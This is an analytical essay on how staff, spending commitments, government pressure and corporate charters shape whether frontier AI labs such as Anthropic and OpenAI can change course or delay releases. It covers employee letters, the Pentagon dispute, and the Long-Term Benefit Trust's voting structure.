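OpenAI's staff did a little better in the same dispute. The company's own Pentagon deal led to internal dissent, a customer boycott of ChatGPT and the resignation of at least one senior employee. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. It is hard to tell how much the staff influenced this, because customers were leaving at the same time. Employee protest may work best when executives can already see that the company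 is losing business.

### Letters across companies

When staff at one lab ask it to refuse something, managers can always answer that a rival will accept. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI tried to address this by writing to both companies at once. Their letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urged both companies' leaders to join Anthropic in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The employees argued that the Pentagon was exploiting each company's fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

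The letter had more than 200 signatures on 27 February (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026) and nearly 900 by 10 March (Fortune, 2026). Most of the early signers worked at Google. When Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* counted just over 450 names, almost 400 were from Google, which leaves more than fifty from OpenAI, or little more than 1% of its staff. About half of the signers had withheld their names from the public. Employees of rival companies also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which Fortune called an unusual show of solidarity.

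The organisers understood that a worried employee is more willing to sign when she can see from a public count that hundreds of others will too. They overlooked the same problem among the executives, who were the ones who had to hold out together. The letter gave neither company any assurance that the other would hold out, and both companies eventually signed.

In July, more than a thousand employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported signers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the total later reached 1,171. The signers worried that AI systems might soon do most AI research, and that progress would then outrun anyone's ability to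 understand or control it.

This time executives signed as well, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Staff can hardly be bargaining with a chief executive who has signed their petition, though they may already have persuaded him. But signing also obliged the labs to do very little, because the request was for tools and did not commit any company to using them. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like the labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily. Any of the executives who signed could have started that work without waiting for the US government.

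The February signers asked their employers to refuse something. The signers of the July letter, a large group of insiders, said that competition stops any one company from slowing down alone, and turned to the government. This is some evidence that leverage has moved outside the labs, but it only shows what the signers believe, and people in a difficult position often believe that someone else is better placed to fix it.

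### Shares and dismissals

A threat to resign works only if managers believe it, and pay affects whether they do. OpenAI's UK subsidiary, which had 110 employees, spent an average of £2.3m on each in 2025, mostly on salaries and share awards, according to its accounts (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). At Anthropic, stock-based pay in the first half of 2026 was $1.9 billion higher than a year before, while cash pay rose by $510 million. Employees who would forfeit shares by leaving will hesitate to resign, and may also hesitate to ask for a delay that could lower the share price.

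Shares can have the opposite effect once employees can sell them, which Anthropic's stock market listing in November should eventually allow. Someone with several million dollars in the bank risks less by disagreeing with her manager. Kedrosky suggests that early employees got their stock at much lower prices than recent ones, though he gives no figures. If so, the people who know the founding norms best are also the freest to leave, while those who joined this year have the most to lose by speaking up. The company's charter determines whether employees can use their shares to outvote anyone.

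Dismissals also matter because other employees draw conclusions from them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the Associated Press reported that month. The company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

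Outsiders can't judge between these accounts without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely right, colleagues who are unsure what they may share will probably tell outsiders less than the policies allow. Labs could reduce this harm by stating exactly what staff may share with an outside assessor.

### What happens when AI does the work

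Staff have always had power over labs because labs needed their work. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, now do much of that work. At Anthropic, agents' combined hours passed those of human employees in March 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the company's study. By August, agents working under employees' direction worked six hours for every hour employees worked, Wilmers and colleagues found, excluding agents running entirely on their own. A Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), gives a ratio of nineteen to one for the research organisation.

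Staff bargaining power depends on how much the lab would lose if particular people stopped working, which these ratios do not measure directly. An hour of an agent's time is not equal to an hour of an engineer's, and Anthropic had commercial reasons to present its agents as productive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays the Guardian's account of outside researchers who questioned the motives behind the study, given how close it came to the stock market listing.

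For now, a lab might lose more than before when an engineer quits, because a whole set of agents is left with nobody to direct it. Agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a human to respond, so the study identifies human attention as the bottleneck. Engineers were submitting about five times as many code changes as they had some months earlier. Hochstein (2026), a software engineer who writes about safety-critical systems, observes in the post *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that Anthropic does not yet trust agents to replace the judgment of its senior engineers.

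But individual employees may also be getting easier to replace. Managers care less about specialised knowledge than they used to, and in 2026 employees with at least a year's service were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month than in 2025. Someone who can move into a colleague's job in a few weeks can also fill in for a colleague who has resigned in protest. So automation may weaken a lone objector while making a large, coordinated walkout more damaging. Staff would need to be well organised to take advantage of that, and Google's case suggests that organising has become harder.

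Anthropic's way of working could add to the difficulty. Agents need written records to work from, and according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the study describes private work, in unlogged meetings and direct messages, as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged". There may be good engineering reasons for discouraging private work, but it leaves employees with fewer places to discuss a grievance before their managers hear about it.

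Staff are also seeing less of the work. Hochstein cites the study's estimate that an engineer or researcher would need 424 hours to read what their agents write in a 168-hour week. Employees have often been the first to notice that a company was doing something dangerous, but they will be less likely to notice if most of what the company does goes unread.

Agents affect culture as well as bargaining. When agents do most of the work, everyday practice depends increasingly on how people have configured them. One product design team at Anthropic switched this spring from writing website text to writing prompts and tests for Claude. A few people in jobs like that could make every agent run an extra safety check from tomorrow without persuading thousands of colleagues, and someone else could remove it just as quickly. This probably makes the lab's practices easier to change than ever and reduces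 the number of people who can change them.

All of this could be temporary. If agents acquire the judgment they now lack, the bottleneck will disappear, and so will most of the power staff get from being able to withhold their work. Employees who want lasting commitments from a lab therefore have a reason to ask for them soon.

### Staying or leaving

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks helped make today's systems possible, told safety-minded employees to leave frontier AI companies. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) argues that the labs' safety work is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio thinks the chief executives talk about the danger but act as though they have no choice. He also quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned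 from Anthropic in September and described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which colleagues accept the race and concentrate on making their own work safe.

Bengio was openly recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded to try to build AI that stays under human control. He reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He may still be right about the labs, but he would naturally think highly of working outside them.

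Joe Benton gave different reasons for leaving Anthropic's safety team to join METR. In Benton (2026), *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, he says competition leads every frontier company to invest too little in safety. He believes the technical means of holding back progress could be built, but that political will and legal protection are missing, since companies that agreed to slow down together might be breaking competition law. He doubts the will can develop while the public cannot see what happens inside the labs. By working at METR, he hopes to show that independent checks are possible, so that companies face stronger incentives to deal with the risks.

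On this account, even a very influential employee could not solve the problem from inside. Persuading Anthropic's leaders to be more careful would not change the competition they face or give them permission to cooperate with OpenAI. This seems a stronger reason to leave than disappointment with a particular chief executive, and it would still apply if the lab's culture were excellent.

Both men concede much of the case for staying. Bengio grants that employees have access to far more information and resources than the public does. Benton reports that former colleagues and others in the same position fear less conscientious people will take their places if they stop. Tenure is another reason to stay. An employee who joined Anthropic before 2025 has been there longer than at least four fifths of her colleagues, and she would lose that standing if she left.

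The replacement argument is weaker than it seems because it also applies to jobs outside the labs. If Benton had stayed, METR would presumably have hired someone else. A person matters more where the next-best candidate would be a poorer substitute, and that varies a great deal from job to job. It can also change as people act on the advice. If many safety-minded researchers follow Bengio and leave, the labs will find it harder to replace them with people who share their concerns, and each one who remains will matter more.

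Bengio's argument depends on what safety staff do. A team restrains its lab when it finds a dangerous flaw and gets a release postponed. If it instead fixes each flaw in time for the launch, it may be helping the lab go faster, though it also makes the product less harmful. Many teams probably do some of both. So a safety researcher deciding whether to stay might ask when her work last delayed a release, and whether anyone else would have delayed it without her.

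Benton thinks the world may contain AI agents smarter than any living person within the next couple of years. Anyone who agrees should give little weight to the seniority she might build up at a lab by 2032, and more to what she could do with her current position. Someone with no position yet, like the woman in the opening example with ten years to give, would have to spend part of that couple of years becoming influential. The smaller organisation therefore looks better for her, provided labs take notice of it.

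METR depends on the labs for much of what it knows about them, including when its assessors work inside one. It needs employees who will answer its questions, explain what the documents leave out and tell it when it is looking in the wrong place. The disagreement over Korbak's conversations with METR therefore matters to both sides of the stay-or-leave dispute. If labs punish staff for being too frank with assessors, Benton will find his new job harder, and his former colleagues will lose one of the more useful things they could do by staying.

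## Do spending commitments and government ties leave a lab free to change course?

Suppose the safety staff who stay at a lab persuade its managers to hold a new model back for six months. The lab still has to pay for the computers it has promised to rent, and a government customer may want the model now. Even managers who agree with their staff may be less free to delay because of promises the lab has already made.

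### Why fixed payments make a delay more expensive

A hypothetical lab's next model would bring in $1 billion a week and need $400 million a week of computing to serve its users. If the lab rents computers by the hour, each week of delay costs it $600 million, because it loses the revenue but doesn't have to pay for the computing. If it has signed a take-or-pay contract, which obliges it to pay for capacity even when it goes unused, each week of delay costs the full $1 billion.

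The lab can recover some of this by giving the idle machines to its researchers, running older models on them or selling the capacity. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) notes that tenants often resell leased capacity as cloud computing. But resale would work badly if every lab slowed down at once, since they would all be trying to sell.

Anthropic's customers are much less tied to it than it is to its suppliers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June they had about $10.8 billion of purchases under contract, less than two thirds of what Anthropic now earns in a quarter. The company told investors that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to have the cash for its commitments. It has been trying to move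 business customers onto multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which would make delaying a model safer because fewer of them could leave for a rival's newer one.

Other companies have also borrowed against the payments they expect from Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Lenders and suppliers in this position have good reason to object if Anthropic slows down, and interests like theirs make a technology hard to control once it has spread.

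### What the labs have promised to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's future commitments range from $417 billion to $900.9 billion, mostly because they count different things. Kahn's totals and the one in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) come from the company's first public filing in October. Two EconoTimes articles, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) and *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), use the two November amendments. AIStockWire compiles its own total.

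| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Hoffman and colleagues | Future leases for computing and infrastructure |
| $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud computing purchases from the main suppliers, at a minimum |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Those purchases plus leases of computing chips |
| $671.5 billion | AIStockWire | Signed computing contracts at their maximum value, without data centre leases |
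| $895.4 billion | EconoTimes | All purchase commitments and leases at 2 November, including leases that have not started |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | Comparable commitments in the 10 November amendment |

The two largest totals overstate how tightly Anthropic has bound itself. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, roughly a quarter, is in arrangements that carry a right to terminate or depend on unmet conditions, such as a landlord getting permits. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion as non-cancellable, but even within that amount, Anthropic could leave its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier committed a serious breach and failed to fix it. However, the totals drawn from the November amendments all exclude another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts that set no fixed sum.

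OpenAI has made no public filing, so its obligations are harder to establish. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion in signed contracts, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. The available documents don't show whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of these commitments. The company plans to spend more than it has signed for. It raised the computing target it gave investors from about $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. It also projected burning through $278 billion in cash.

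OpenAI can still cut plans that it has not turned into contracts. But it expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in, so it has to keep persuading investors to cover the difference, and they can question any delay.

### How long could Anthropic hold back a release?

Under the 2 November amendment, Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, or about $17.5 billion a quarter. That is slightly more than its latest quarterly revenue of $17 billion. The company expects to pay about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. If that total includes the first year's payments, the rest averages about $29 billion a quarter from October 2027.

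Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, counting cash, short-term investments and a credit line. Its costs other than computing, including wages, averaged about $2.4 billion a quarter in the first half of the year. The company has grown since, so $4 billion a quarter is a reasonable allowance for these costs.

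Now suppose Anthropic releases nothing new from 1 October 2026, raises no more money and buys no computing beyond its commitments. In billions of dollars, after n quarters it has:

money left = 146.6 + revenue received − committed payments − 4n

| Revenue during the delay | Money runs out after |
|---|---|
| Stays at $17 billion a quarter | 36 months |
| Falls by 10% each quarter | 26 months |
| Falls by 25% each quarter | 22 months |
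| Stops completely | 18 months |

These estimates are generous in some ways, since lenders might withdraw the credit line and the table omits the extra $150 billion or more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the money in hand at $131 billion, which would shorten the first case to 33 months. But the table also omits the November stock market listing, whose base offering came to about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If all of that went to the company, it could just about last until the end of 2030 on revenue of $17 billion a quarter. After that, its committed payments drop to an average of about $7.5 billion a quarter.

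Anthropic could certainly afford to delay a model by three or six months, even with its computing bills. The more realistic fear is lost growth. Suppose revenue would otherwise grow by 20% a quarter, and a three-month delay holds it flat for one quarter before growth resumes. Anthropic would then lose about $18 billion in sales over the first year, more than its current quarterly sales. It would survive, but it would have to explain the loss to its new shareholders.

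The flat-revenue case also roughly shows what would happen if all the labs together stopped releasing models, since none would lose customers to a rival's newer model. Over a year, Anthropic would use up about an eighth of the $146.6 billion. Its commitments therefore don't rule out the kind of coordinated slowdown that the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* want to make possible. OpenAI would probably find it harder, because it depends more on investors who are paying for growth.

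The position gets worse with time if revenue doesn't grow. From October 2027, revenue of $17 billion a quarter would leave Anthropic about $16 billion short each quarter. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth case, near the tenth percentile of its expectations, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. A company that really did this would also have some slack for safety delays, but managers can use up that slack by signing more contracts. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud alone was $6.8 billion higher in the November amendment than a week earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

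Someone who wants to protect a lab's ability to delay might do better to argue about the next computing contract than the next release. They could ask for a right to postpone payments, or for a reserve that managers may spend only on a safety delay. Covering six months of payments at the first year's rate would take about $35 billion.

### Norms that cost little and norms that cost revenue

Spending commitments mainly make it harder for a lab to follow norms that reduce its revenue. Postponing a release or turning away a customer loses sales, and fixed payments make those losses harder to absorb. Even a heavily indebted lab can still publish a safety report or let in outside assessors, since doing so mostly takes staff time and risks embarrassment.

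Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, found roughly this division in Anthropic's October filing. On his reading, the company will accept embedded evaluators (outside safety assessors who work inside a lab with access like an employee's) whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety. He may be right, since companies write these documents to reassure investors, but investors who bought shares relying on the filing could reasonably complain if it turned out to be wrong.

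Refusing customers is expensive too. EconoTimes reported that customers Anthropic had flagged accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue, and that the company warned investors stricter enforcement might slow its growth. If the share was the same in the third quarter, those customers brought in between $850 million and $1.2 billion that quarter.

Norms that are easy to adopt can become hard to follow. An assessor who finds a serious flaw gives managers a reason to delay, and managers who fear that result can restrict what the assessor sees. A company can also write a safety threshold years before it has to obey it. In its November amendment, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, which would bring extra safety rules into force. Its actions then will be better evidence of its norms than the policy itself. Labs do sometimes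 keep to a norm when it sets them back, as OpenAI did in September when it shelved a model that had done badly in alignment tests.

Transparency is therefore easier to win for someone trying to change a lab from inside. It may matter a good deal if it gives outsiders the evidence they need to demand a delay.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

Anthropic's most public refusal was to the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that its Claude models would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic argued that AI was not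 yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

Anthropic and the government also had practical disputes. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users because of restrictions Anthropic had built in. The two sides also disagreed about whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation already under way overseas.

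After months of failed negotiations, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March 2026 under two laws. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the move unprecedented. Hegseth also ordered military contractors to stop all business with the company, and Trump banned it across the government. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had by then signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits, but it did not stop these measures.

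Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August (on the 27th, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*), Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She struck down one designation and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk under a 2018 law on supply chains. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly restricted model might shut down in the middle of an operation. They decided he had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term he thought essential, not because of its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson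 dissented.

Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case on 13 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, although the majority had found that it received both. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court was likely to take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a short record to predict from. Unless the court rules otherwise, the military and contractors working for it cannot use Claude.

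Anthropic told the courts that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The $200 million contract was a small part of that. It equalled about a seventh of Anthropic's quarterly revenue when signed, but roughly one day's sales a year later. Most of the damage must have come from other customers, such as defence contractors who had to drop Claude or thought it prudent to. Even so, quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September. That growth made it easier for Anthropic to absorb the losses and stand on principle, though people usually expect growth to make a lab less willing to do so.

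### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, part of the same department apparently wanted AI companies to do less. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects sensitive government networks and spies on foreign ones, had asked the two companies to pause their research on cryptography. The agency also wanted them to limit further work to a small team coordinating with it.

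The two companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before publishing the statement. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models helping people develop new attacks. Both companies decided to adopt the newer standards earlier than planned, in the first half of 2027.

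They announced secrecy but not a pause, and secrecy was the easier part of what the agency reportedly wanted. Keeping a discovery secret loses a lab few customers, whereas stopping a line of research could let a rival get ahead. The lack of an announcement doesn't prove they refused a pause, because they might have agreed to one in private.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues that nobody can assume the discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If she is right, a pause by two American companies would give the government little extra time, and defenders would lose some of the people best placed to find replacements.

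### Do governments take away the labs' freedom or give outsiders a way in?

One reading of these events is that governments are taking away the labs' freedom to set their own norms. The appeals court came close to endorsing this for military uses, since the majority wrote that the president and the secretary must balance the risks. But Hegseth, despite his power, didn't get Anthropic to change its terms, so by the test for an open window, Anthropic was closed to him on this point. Anyone who agrees with its limits on weapons and surveillance should be glad of that, because a lab that resists pressure is hard to corrupt, even though it is also hard to reform.

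The pressure seems to have worked better on Google and OpenAI, which accepted terms like those Anthropic had refused. In requesting a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Anthropic has a stake in the outcome, but its argument is plausible, and a smaller lab might not survive what Anthropic survived.

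Alternatively, governments may give outsiders a new way to change the labs. Hegseth and the NSA are outsiders in the sense that neither has shares or a vote in any lab, but most people who want to influence AI have less access than they do. A university researcher or campaign group would first have to persuade officials, who would then have to persuade the company. Officials also have their own aims. In 2026 they pressed for fewer limits on weapons and surveillance and, reportedly, for more limits on cryptography. Someone worried about stolen models or cyberattacks therefore has a fair chance of being heard, but someone worried about the government's own surveillance has very little.

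This kind of influence may not last. A new secretary could drop the designation or a court could overturn it, while a statute would usually be harder to undo. For now, officials also often depend on the labs to know what to ask for. The two companies had themselves told the government about the weaknesses in cryptography, so the NSA's request probably began with people inside the labs deciding to report what they had found.

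## Who can still change the labs' charters?

A company's charter is usually harder to change than a safety policy or a government order. This legal document determines who elects the directors, what each kind of share can vote on and who must approve changes to those rules. Founders and investors can use it to entrench a rule, or make it legally hard to change, through measures such as special share classes or supermajority votes. OpenAI rewrote its charter in October 2025, and Anthropic rewrote its own in autumn 2026.

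### Why a listing or a restructuring matters so much

A private company can change its charter whenever its main shareholders agree, and they are few enough to negotiate with. When the company lists on a stock market, many new investors buy shares on the charter's terms, which include how much say they will have over later changes. So the people who write the charter just before the listing also decide who can amend it afterwards.

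Anthropic gave its founders new voting rights in about eight weeks. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report on 25 September that the company was asking its shareholders to approve the rights, and it listed on 19 November. The existing shareholders could have held out for different terms, but no public official had to approve the terms. The prospectus states that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has neither approved nor disapproved of the shares. OpenAI, by contrast, had to satisfy two state attorneys general before it could restructure.

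Imprinting research would call both episodes sensitive periods, long after the companies' founding. Very few people could take part in either.

### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, divides money and votes among five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
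| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

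The general vote covers almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of the other three directors. The founders control it with a fairly small stake. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, puts their ordinary holdings at about 240 million shares each, or roughly a tenth of the company for all seven combined. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and could give away 98% and still keep a say over the Class F share. Selling more stock to the public doesn't dilute the Class F share either.

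A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share. All seven still take part, so four can decide. The share lapses only after the number of founders in their joint company has stayed below three for 90 days, so if three were left, two could control the general vote.

Ordinary shareholders, including employees, decide a matter only if the founders can't muster a majority, in which case the Class F share follows the split among Class A votes. Otherwise, according to the filing, they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", so staff can't outvote the founders by accumulating stock.

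Amazon and Google have no general vote at Anthropic, although *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts their stakes after the listing at 14.6% and 13.4%. Their influence comes from supply and financing contracts.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is more unusual. It has places for five trustees, who Anthropic says hold no equity and don't share in its profits. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. They have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Their power comes from choosing a majority of the board, which can replace the chief executive.

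The Trust's majority is less secure than it sounds. Zinner notes that filling one of its four seats requires additional approval, so the Trust can fill only three by itself. The Trust also hasn't always used its power to fill seats. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still vacant on 7 October, when the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) described the board in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. For those five months the Trust had no majority, because the board had three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break ties.

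### Who can overrule, amend or end the Trust?

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trustees would at first elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the Trust was designed to make the trustees independent enough to balance the public's interests with stockholders' interests.

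The company called the arrangement an experiment and let a supermajority of stockholders change it. That was reasonable for something so new, since trustees who pick their own successors could turn out to be careless or eccentric. Collingridge would also have recommended it, because it kept an early decision correctable. But the arrangement may not be much of a safeguard when investors want something the trustees oppose, since the investors can remove it.

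*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The rules have changed several times since the Trust began.

| Rules in force | Who had to agree to weaken the Trust |
|---|---|
| 2023 design | A supermajority of stockholders, even if the trustees objected |
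| 2024 charter | Enough shareholders to meet a special voting threshold, and 75% of the directors |
| Charter of September 2026 | The Trust itself and supermajorities of several share classes, unless the separate trust agreement allowed another way |
| After the listing | The founders and the employees together, even if the trustees object |

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of the charter as it stood in 2024, describes that year's rule. Anthropic had five board seats, so 75% meant four directors. Once the Trust had elected three directors, changing the Trust's clauses would have required the support of at least two of them.

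The September 2026 charter had no clause letting shareholders override the Trust. loops inferred that any such mechanism had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The company had also not published a voting agreement that seems to include the Trust and might restrict whom it can appoint. Someone who read only the charter would therefore have thought the Trust safer than it may have been.

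Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust after the listing. The employees would presumably vote through their Class E shares, which Popular AI says carry votes on specified protections.

So the filing addresses much of the critics' original complaint. They worried that investors would get rid of a Trust that cost them money. Outside investors no longer seem able to do that on their own, but the founders and staff can. Anyone who trusts the founders more than Amazon will think this an improvement, though the trustees still keep their power only as long as the people they may need to restrain allow it.

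We can't tell from the filing whether the trustees would use their power. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, calls choosing five people for such decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which Frazier thought might preserve the company's mission or make the trustees less independent.

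The present trustees are a former Federal Reserve chair, a Harvard physicist, and the heads of a health charity and a national security think tank. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems fair. Ben Bernanke could probably tell if a company's accounts or management were in trouble, but he would have to rely on someone else to tell him that a model was dangerous. Frazier also found no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring managers to defer to the board on whether to release such a model.

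### How a proposal to weaken the Trust would pass or fail

Suppose some of the founders decide the Trust is too cautious and want to cut its seats from four to two, but the trustees object.

1. At least four of the seven founders have to support the proposal. If only three do, the Class F share follows the public's vote and the founders lose control of the result.
2. The board has to put the amendment forward, because Delaware law requires this for changes to a charter. If all the seats are full and the Trust's four directors vote against it, the proposal fails by four votes to three. The founders would need to win over one of the four, and the Trust could remove that director first.
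3. The proposal then goes to the general vote. The founders win by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every other share votes against them.
4. The trustees refuse their consent. Delaware law normally gives a class of shares its own vote on an amendment that harms its special rights, and the Trust holds the only Class T share. On Mowshowitz's reading, the employees can break this deadlock. If they side with the founders, the Trust loses two seats, and if they don't, it keeps all four.

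If the power to overrule the Trust lies in the trust agreement, the board might not get a say, because changing that agreement is separate from amending the charter. The founders would then need only each other's support and the staff's.

The employees' vote is therefore the Trust's most important protection against the founders. It could be a strong one, since many people joined Anthropic because of its mission. But most of the staff were hired recently by managers the founders appointed. Many also own shares and would gain if a less cautious board raised their value.

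The closest precedent is discouraging. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors pressured the board, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, so the episode did not test whether staff would defend a safety decision. It does suggest that employees will side with a popular chief executive over a board they hardly know.

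The trustees' directors could also dismiss Amodei as chief executive before any vote took place, but the founders and employees could then take away the Trust's seats. Both sides have good reason to avoid this fight, which probably gives the trustees some influence in private. It also makes them less likely to use their powers in anything short of an emergency.

### OpenAI's Foundation and its promises to two states

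OpenAI's commercial business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Stokel-Walker reports that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns only 26% of the equity but controls the company because it can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. Anthropic's Trust can appoint and remove only four of Anthropic's seven directors.

The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, had authority over the charity's assets and could have sued to stop the change. OpenAI made commitments to them in return for their agreement not to object. Its memorandum with California confirms the Foundation's power over directors. Under the memorandum, the non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can also require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

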